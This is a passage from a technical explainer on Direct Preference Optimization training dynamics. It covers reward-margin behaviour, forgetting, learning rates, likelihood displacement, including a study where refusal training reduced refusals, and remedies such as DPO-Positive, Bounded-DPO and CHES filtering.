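In a real run, updates on other pairs also change a pair's gap (see the section on the forum run). *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this gradient interference. In its experiments, an update on a single pair barely affected unrelated answers, but in a batch, the gradient from one pair also changed related answers in other pairs.

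In an example with two weights, both starting at 0, and β = 0.1, the gap of pair 1 has gradient (3, 1) and the gap of pair 2 has gradient (−3, 1). Their dot product is −8, so a gradient step on one pair widens its gap but narrows the other's.

| Training so far | Weights | Gap of pair 1 | Gap of pair 2 | Margins at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Pair 1, with C = 2 | (6, 2) | 20 | −16 | 2.0 and −1.6 |
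| Then pair 2, with C = 3 | (−3, 5) | −4 | 14 | −0.4 and 1.4 |

Training on pair 2 has erased the gain on pair 1. Including pair 1 in the second step would not have fully prevented its gap from narrowing, because after the first step pair 1's gradient weight is only 0.12, while pair 2's is 0.83.

The two pairs are nevertheless compatible, since weights of (0, 20) give both a gap of 20 nats. If training had used both pairs together from the start, their opposing pulls on the first weight would have cancelled and both gaps would have grown. Mixing the pairs is a better remedy than lowering the learning rate, because training on pair 1 and then pair 2 at a lower rate would only have taken longer to reach the same result.

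Contradictory labels are the extreme case: their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and no model parameters can satisfy both. Once a batch has moved the margin to 2 in one direction, the gradient from the opposite label has a weight of 0.88 and pushes the margin back.

An average can hide such a conflict. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), Yao, Cai and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B on answers expressing different opinions about global issues. The margin on majority opinions rose during DPO, while the margin on minority opinions was negative and kept falling, so more training would not have corrected it. To address this, they had the model first predict which opinion to express, then learn preferences between answers given that opinion.

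### A gap that closed after a change of data

Bhandari and colleagues directly measured closing gaps in the two-stage runs described in the opening section. The table shows results on held-out pairs for the first objective, scored against the original model.

| First objective, then second | Margin on the first objective, before and after the second stage | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
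| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 0.731 to 0.228 | 66.1% to 55.4% |
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 0.925 to 0.707 | 67.0% to 61.4% |
| Coherence, then verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 0.925 to 0.720 | 66.0% to 57.0% |
| Verbosity, then coherence (HelpSteer2) | 4.048 to 3.776 | 86.1% to 80.1% |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 14.071 to 16.930 | 95.6% to 95.9% |

The first row most clearly supports von Csefalvay's mention of forgetting. Its margin fell by more than two thirds, though accuracy stayed above the 50% expected from a model with no learned preference. The last row shows that a second stage can also widen the earlier gap.

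The gradients of the two objectives were nearly at right angles in every setting, so Bhandari and colleagues found little evidence that one objective directly opposed the other. They suggest indirect drift in the weights instead. But an average over a batch can be close to zero even if some pairs help and others hurt, and slight opposition can add up over many steps. The measurement also covered only the LoRA weights.

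The second stage's training log would not have shown this forgetting, because it covers only the new pairs. Detecting it requires keeping a sample of the old pairs and scoring them against a fixed reference.

### How strong is the case against high learning rates?

Published learning-rate sweeps give little direct support to the other half of the rule, because they tend to report answer quality without the reward curves. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (October 2025) describes one sweep for the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. The SFT stage had used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the team tried rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ for preference training. Rates about a tenth of the SFT rate improved the model, while higher ones lowered its scores when it reasoned at length before answering. Without that reasoning, the best rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, a quarter of the SFT rate.

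The sweep shows that a high learning rate can damage a model, but it used a related loss, APO-zero, and its results don't include whether the margin closed. Khorasani and colleagues tested rates from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ with variants of DPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. None of the 12 configurations collapsed, though a fivefold range may be too narrow to include a rate that causes collapse.

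*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) offers better evidence that large steps can destabilise DPO. Its runs, many of which generated new answers during training, often diverged suddenly. Raising AdamW's ε made this less frequent. The paper suggests that this is because a small ε keeps updates large and noisy even when the gradient is close to zero. A larger ε also slowed learning, which a higher learning rate could offset.

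This could explain a gap that closes late in a run, after most pairs have saturated. It is still a hypothesis because the paper doesn't report reward margins for the runs that diverged. The claim that converging rewards indicate too high a learning rate is therefore based mainly on practitioners' reports, and von Csefalvay's post includes no data for it.

### What to check, in order

1. **Plot the margin on a fixed set of held-out pairs.** If it is steady or rising, the rewards are only moving in step, and lowering the learning rate will not separate them. If the chosen answers need to stay likely, consider a loss with a term for their likelihood, or pairs with fewer shared words.

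2. **If the margin never opened, check the step size and then the labels.** The HelpSteer3 section describes how to recognise steps that are too small. If a higher learning rate doesn't help, have a stronger judge relabel a sample. Poor agreement supports replacing the labels or removing near-ties. Raising β is a stopgap.

3. **If the margin closed, look for a change in the setup.** A sudden return to zero after resuming a run suggests that the software loaded the latest checkpoint as the reference. A held-out margin that mirrors the training margin below zero suggests swapped chosen and rejected columns in one of the two files. Correct the error before tuning anything.

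4. **Compare the margin with loss and accuracy on the same pairs.** A smaller average margin can be an improvement. If two pairs move from margins of 10 and −2 to margins of 4 and 1, the average drops from 4 to 2.5, but the mean loss falls from 1.06 to 0.17 and both pairs are now correct. That run needs no remedy.

5. **Score old training pairs as well as held-out ones, grouped by source.** If only the held-out margin closed, stop earlier or add training data closer to the held-out prompts. If the groups from early in the run lost their margins, shuffle the data or mix some of those pairs into later batches. If pairs with similar prompts moved in opposite directions, look for contradictory labels.

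6. **Repeat the decline with smaller steps.** Return to the last good checkpoint and halve the learning rate, using each batch twice in a row so that the total movement stays about the same. If the gap now stays open, the steps were too large, and a lower learning rate is the right remedy. Hugging Face recommends searching between a fifth and a twentieth of the SFT rate. If the gap closes at the same point in the data, the cause is more likely to be the pairs themselves, and a lower rate will only delay the decline.

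## A growing margin while the chosen reward falls: Pythia-410M and lost refusals

In the Llama run on TL;DR, the margin grew while the chosen summaries became less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while training reduces the preference loss.

The margin can't show displacement, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that reward accuracy can't either. The chosen reward can, but it doesn't show which answers gained the lost probability, and whether the fall matters depends on which answers those are.

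### Where the probability went in Pythia-410M

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset for five or six epochs. They tracked other answers as well as the chosen and rejected ones.

DPO widened the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected answers by 14.45 nats, but both became less likely. Chosen answers lost 11.90 nats and rejected answers lost 26.35, while unrelated answers lost 27.55. The model's own most likely output gained 5.85 nats, making it about 350 times as likely as before. If β was 0.1, the logged margin would have been a healthy-looking 1.4 and the logged chosen reward −1.2.

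The table compares DPO with four alternatives on the same model and data. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls each implicit reward towards a fixed target. DPO-Shift and Gate-DPO weaken the push against rejected answers. Changes are in nats.

| Method | Gap | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
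| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

IPO and Gate-DPO reached the same gap, but the chosen answers became less likely under IPO and more likely under Gate-DPO. DPO-Shift had the largest gap, so selecting a run by gap alone would have favored it, even though its chosen answers lost almost as much likelihood as they did under DPO.

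The size of the fall varied greatly between models. On the same dataset, DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen answers by 6.24 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. The LLaMA result is less reassuring than it looks, because the gap between chosen and rejected answers had grown by only 0.8 nats, so the policy had barely changed and there had been little chance for the chosen answers to fall.

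### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked many variations of the chosen and rejected answers during DPO and found that none of them became more likely. They attribute this to the squeezing effect, which comes from the way language models calculate probabilities.

A model gives each possible next token a score. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a gradient step of size c lowers the log-probability of one token, whose probability is p. That token's score falls by c(1 − p). The score of every other token rises by c times its own probability, so the most likely of them rises the most.

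The table shows one step with c = 1. The step pushes down D, the least likely token, in the middle columns and A, the most likely token, in the last column.

| Token | Before | Change in score when D is the target | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +0.60 | 69.2% | 45.0% |
| B | 25% | +0.25 | 20.3% | 35.9% |
| C | 14% | +0.14 | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| D | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

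D started with a probability of only 1%, so nearly all of A's gain of more than 9 percentage points came from B and C. Pushing A down instead made every other token more likely.

Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that the target always becomes less likely and the most likely other option always becomes more likely. The remaining options only tend to lose probability, and this tendency is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few options and when the target is already unlikely. The push against D also hardly weakens as D becomes very unlikely, because 1 − p stays close to 1, so only the gradient weight σ(−m) reduces it.

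DPO pushes the chosen answer up at the same time. The two pushes would cancel if both answers were single tokens following the same prompt and training could set each score independently. The chosen token's score would then rise by c, the rejected token's would fall by c, and all other scores would stay the same. But once two longer answers diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text. The squeeze then happens in the context of the rejected answer, and shared weights can carry it over to the chosen one. Ren and Sutherland caution that the full process is more complicated in a language model than in their classifier.

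The theory suggests that DPO should do more damage when another model wrote the rejected answers, since those answers usually start out unlikely under the policy. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested this with a small network that chose among ten answers to each of four prompts. The chosen answers first became more likely, then less likely, while answers absent from the data became more likely. The effect was mild when both the chosen and rejected answers started out fairly likely.

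Yan and colleagues also argue that the rejected answer comes to dominate training because the loss's derivative with respect to its probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The derivative does grow this way, but a network adjusts scores rather than probabilities, and the softmax cancels the growth. The derivative with respect to the rejected token's score is βσ(−m)(1 − p), which never exceeds β. A persistent push on that score seems a better explanation than an exploding gradient.

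Squeezing can also occur outside DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the reinforcement learning method GRPO also uses negative gradients, as does machine unlearning, which trains a model to forget something.

Nothing in the DPO loss counteracts the fall in the chosen reward. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss follows from a weaker version of RLHF's objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Each of these answers adds its reference probability times t log t to the penalty, where t = π/π_ref. Since t log t is 0 at t = 1 and lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, the weaker penalty favours policies that make the dataset's answers less likely. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every answer in it, the optimal policy gives each answer in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability.

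That is a fall of at least 1 nat, which is a chosen reward of −0.1 or lower at β = 0.1. The proof shows that a fall is compatible with the loss, but it doesn't predict one as large as Pythia's 11.90 nats.

### Preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues found displacement even when they trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each model had first gone through a round of SFT, and the prompts asked whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten prompts, fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

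This can happen because training can't set each token's score independently. The model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token in its vocabulary as another vector. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden embedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the score of any token whose vector points in that direction.

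Suppose "Yes", "No" and "Never" have values of +2, −2 and −3 along one direction, and "No" and "Never" are otherwise identical. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training moves the embedding in the positive direction, towards "Yes". A move of 0.5 raises the score for "Yes" by 1 and lowers the scores for "No" by 1 and "Never" by 1.5.

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 85% | 52% |
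| Never (rejected) | 5% | 2% |
| Yes | 10% | 46% |

"No" was 17 times as likely as "Never" and is now 28 times as likely, so the margin has grown. But the model has also become less likely to answer negatively, when the trainer only wanted it to prefer one negative answer to another.

### Training to refuse, and refusing less

The same thing happened in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a public test set, they sampled two answers from the model and had a judge model label each as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two.

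DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The models were trained only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. These pairs taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like "No" and "Never", and probability moved to answers that complied. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

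The models had written both answers in every pair themselves, so sampling from the policy doesn't reliably prevent displacement. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labeled answers from a range of other models, the chosen answers became more likely and the refusal rate didn't drop. In this experiment, the difference between the two answers mattered more than their source.

### Finding the pairs that cause it

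To find the harmful pairs before training, Razin and colleagues devised the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. For each answer, one adds up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts its tokens. With u as the sum for the chosen answer and v as the sum for the rejected one,

CHES = u·v − ‖u‖².

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The formula resembles the gradient condition in the previous section but uses embeddings instead of gradients, so computing the score requires only a forward pass.

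For example, let u = (3, 1). A rejected answer with v = (3, −1) gives a score of 8 − 10 = −2, while one with v = (4, 1) gives 13 − 10 = +3. Length also affects the score, because hidden embeddings tend to point in broadly similar directions. A rejected answer twice as long as the chosen one might have v = (6, 2), which gives 20 − 10 = +10.

Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Without exception, the higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its chosen answers fell, and training on the lowest-scoring groups raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a more obvious measure of similarity, didn't predict the fall.

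For the refusal data, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores. DPO on those pairs raised the refusal rate. Training on fewer pairs would by itself reduce drift, but wouldn't explain an increase in refusals. Keeping all the pairs and adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

The filter has to discard most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs may still contain useful information, even if a margin loss handles them badly. CHES also predicts only how far the chosen answer's probability will fall, not which answers will become more likely instead.

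### A condition for protecting the chosen answer

One can also keep the pairs and change how hard the loss pushes on each answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, derive how the two pushes must compare. Let a and b be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, as in the previous section, and let w be the weight of the upward push divided by the weight of the downward push. If a·b is positive, which is typical, a small step lowers neither the chosen answer nor raises the rejected one when

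a·b/‖a‖² ≤ w ≤ ‖b‖²/(a·b).

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Both answers lose probability when w is below the band and gain probability when w is above it. In DPO, w is always 1, even when the band doesn't include 1.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected reward in the loss by a factor f below 1, which makes w = 1/f. The next table applies this method to one of the previous section's pairs, with a = (2, 1) and b = (4, 1). The band for this pair runs only from 1.80 to 1.89. All rows use the same overall step size so that they are comparable.

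| f | w | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1 | −4 | −8 | +4 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | −1.75 | −3.75 | +2 |
| 0.54 | 1.85 | +0.14 | −0.18 | +0.32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | +2.75 | +4.75 | −2 |

Protecting the chosen answer reduces the growth in the gap by more than nine tenths, because the two gradients are nearly parallel. The band is wider when the gradients are less similar.

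Yang and colleagues checked both sides of this trade-off on UltraFeedback with a Llama 3 8B SFT model. A smaller f would make the chosen answer more likely for 71% of pairs and shrink the gap for 82%. After training, a smaller f did make the chosen answers more likely, and it reduced reward accuracy, though accuracy fell only slightly at f = 0.9 or 0.95. When f was raised to 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

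### What the remedies do to the two curves

The other remedies also change w, but most do so during training. In the table, m is the margin, α and λ are settings the user chooses, and ρ is the policy's probability for the rejected answer divided by the reference model's.

| Remedy | Value of w | Chosen reward | Rejected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term on the chosen answer | 1 + α/(βσ(−m)) | Rises, possibly to its ceiling | Can fall very far, or rise with the chosen one |
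| DPO-Positive | 1 + λ below a chosen reward of 0, otherwise 1 | Resists falling below 0 | Keeps falling |
| Bounded-DPO | 1 + (1 − λ)/(λρ) | Rises | Falls, with a weakening push |
| Gate-DPO | 1/g, where g is a gate between 0 and 1 | Rises slightly | Falls much less |
| Filtering by CHES | 1 | Rises on the pairs that remain | Falls relative to the chosen one |

**A likelihood term** adds −α log π(chosen) to the loss. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, w starts at 21 and grows as the pair saturates, so the run gradually turns into SFT on the chosen answers. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. With this loss, the probability of the chosen answers approached 100%, and the policy moved far from the reference. In some of Chen and colleagues' runs, CPO, a related loss with a likelihood term, made both answers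 more likely.

**DPO-Positive** subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen reward is negative. Take a pair with a chosen reward of −0.5 and a rejected reward of −3.0. The margin is 2.5, so DPO nearly stops training on the pair. With λ = 5, DPO-Positive subtracts 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which brings the margin to zero and the gradient weight back to 0.5. Most of the gradient then goes toward making the chosen answer more likely. Once the chosen reward is above zero, the loss is the same as DPO's, and suppressing the rejected answer is again enough to lower the loss.

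Cho and colleagues' **Bounded-DPO** replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the policy (weight λ) and the reference model (weight 1 − λ). However unlikely the policy makes the rejected answer, the mixture can't fall below 1 − λ times the reference probability. At λ = 0.5, the rejected answer can therefore contribute at most 0.69 nats to the gap, and the rest must come from the chosen answer. With this λ, the chosen answer in a single pair also keeps at least half its original probability if the pair's loss never rises. But the loss is lowest when the policy gives the chosen answer with certainty, so a very long run could still memorise it.

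**Gate-DPO** multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate g, which depends on how likely the rejected answer still is:

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10)),

where s is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The gate is almost fully open at s = 0.20, half open at 0.10 and nearly closed at 0.05, where g is 0.076. Closing it also keeps the pair active. In the opening section's worked pair, where the chosen answer gained 5 nats and the rejected one lost 20, that gate would cut the margin from 2.5 to 0.65. The chosen answer's gradient weight would then rise from 0.08 to 0.34, while the push against the rejected answer would drop to a third of its former strength.

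The gate targets rejected answers that the policy already separates easily but that still produce large, noisy gradients. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, calls these "easy negatives."

**BPO** (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pushes on only one answer at a time, so it doesn't fit the table. It replaces the margin with the smaller of two numbers, the chosen reward and −α times the rejected reward. If the rewards are −1.5 and −4.0, DPO's margin is 2.5. With α = 1, BPO uses −1.5 instead and pushes only on the chosen answer. The loss therefore can't be low while the chosen reward is negative.

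### Do the protected models answer better?

The evidence that these methods change the reward curves is stronger than the evidence that they improve answers. Cho and colleagues report that Bounded-DPO scored 27.2% on IFEval with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 25.3% for DPO, and 74.3% compared with 72.7% with a 7-billion-parameter model. IFEval has 541 prompts and each method had one run, so chance could account for differences of this size. Mouiche and Bahi had judge models compare answers to 30 prompts, and the gated versions won 52% to 69% of comparisons with their ungated counterparts. These results are encouraging, but the test was very small.

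BPO has the largest reported gains over DPO across several models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.7%, against 41.0% for DPO and 44.9% for DPO-Positive. Part of the gain came from switching to a hinge loss, since BPO's margin with DPO's logistic loss raised the average to only 44.5%.

Chen and colleagues propose reward calibration, which continually adjusts w towards the middle of the band. For DPO on Mistral-7B, it raised the average over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%, but on Qwen2.5-7B only from 44.8% to 45.3%. The Mistral gain looks more like recovery from a failed run than a normal improvement. Without calibration, the DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, which is about chance level, while five of the six other methods they tested scored about 60% uncalibrated. But the uncalibrated DPO model still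 solved 37.6% of the GSM8K problems, almost as many as the calibrated one, so displacement may not be the whole explanation.

DPO-Shift is a counterexample, because it made chosen answers more likely than DPO did without improving the models' own answers. At f = 0.95, the typical probability of a token in a held-out chosen answer was 22%, compared with 5% after DPO. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores conversations out of 10, that setting matched DPO for Qwen 2 7B and scored slightly lower for Llama 3 8B.

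### When a fall is harmless

A good answer usually has many equally good paraphrases, so a model can give one wording less probability without losing the content. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 96% to 27%, but much of the lost probability went to "yes" and to "Yes" with a space before it.

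Some fall in the chosen reward may even be necessary. The average should drop if SFT has already taught the reference model to write answers like the chosen ones, as explained in the summarisation section. The best Command R answers came from models that gave the chosen answers only a moderate likelihood. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, because DPO has improved many chat models despite it.

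The reward curves don't show which of the two cases has occurred. In the next example, a model answers an unsafe prompt, and both the chosen and rejected answers are refusals with a particular wording.

| Model | Chosen wording | Rejected wording | Other refusals | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 10% | 55% | 25% |
| After a benign fall | 2% | 0.2% | 87.8% | 10% |
| After a harmful fall | 2% | 0.2% | 27.8% | 70% |

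At β = 0.1, both trained models have a chosen reward of −0.16, a rejected reward of −0.39 and a margin of 0.23, but one refuses 90% of the time and the other 30%.

The unrelated answers that Mouiche and Bahi tracked lost 27.55 nats, which shows that the push against the rejected answers spread widely. This loss doesn't establish that Pythia became worse either, because an answer to some other question should be unlikely. Whether it became worse depends on the quality of the output that gained probability.

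A falling chosen reward is riskier when few answers are acceptable, as in refusals, classification and mathematics, because most of the other answers that could gain probability are wrong. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, DPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over the five benchmarks from 35.0% to 41.0%, but the number of AIME 2024 problems it solved fell from seven to two out of 30. With so few problems, some of that drop could be chance. In open-ended chat, most of the lost probability may go to other good answers.

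One can tell which kind of fall has occurred by sampling several answers to the same prompts from both the reference model and the trained model, then sorting them by outcome rather than wording, such as whether each answer refuses or complies, is right or wrong, or gives one label or another. If the share of acceptable answers holds steady or grows, the falling chosen reward needs no remedy. If the share shrinks, the next step is to read the answers that replaced the acceptable ones, along with the training pairs that have the highest CHES scores.
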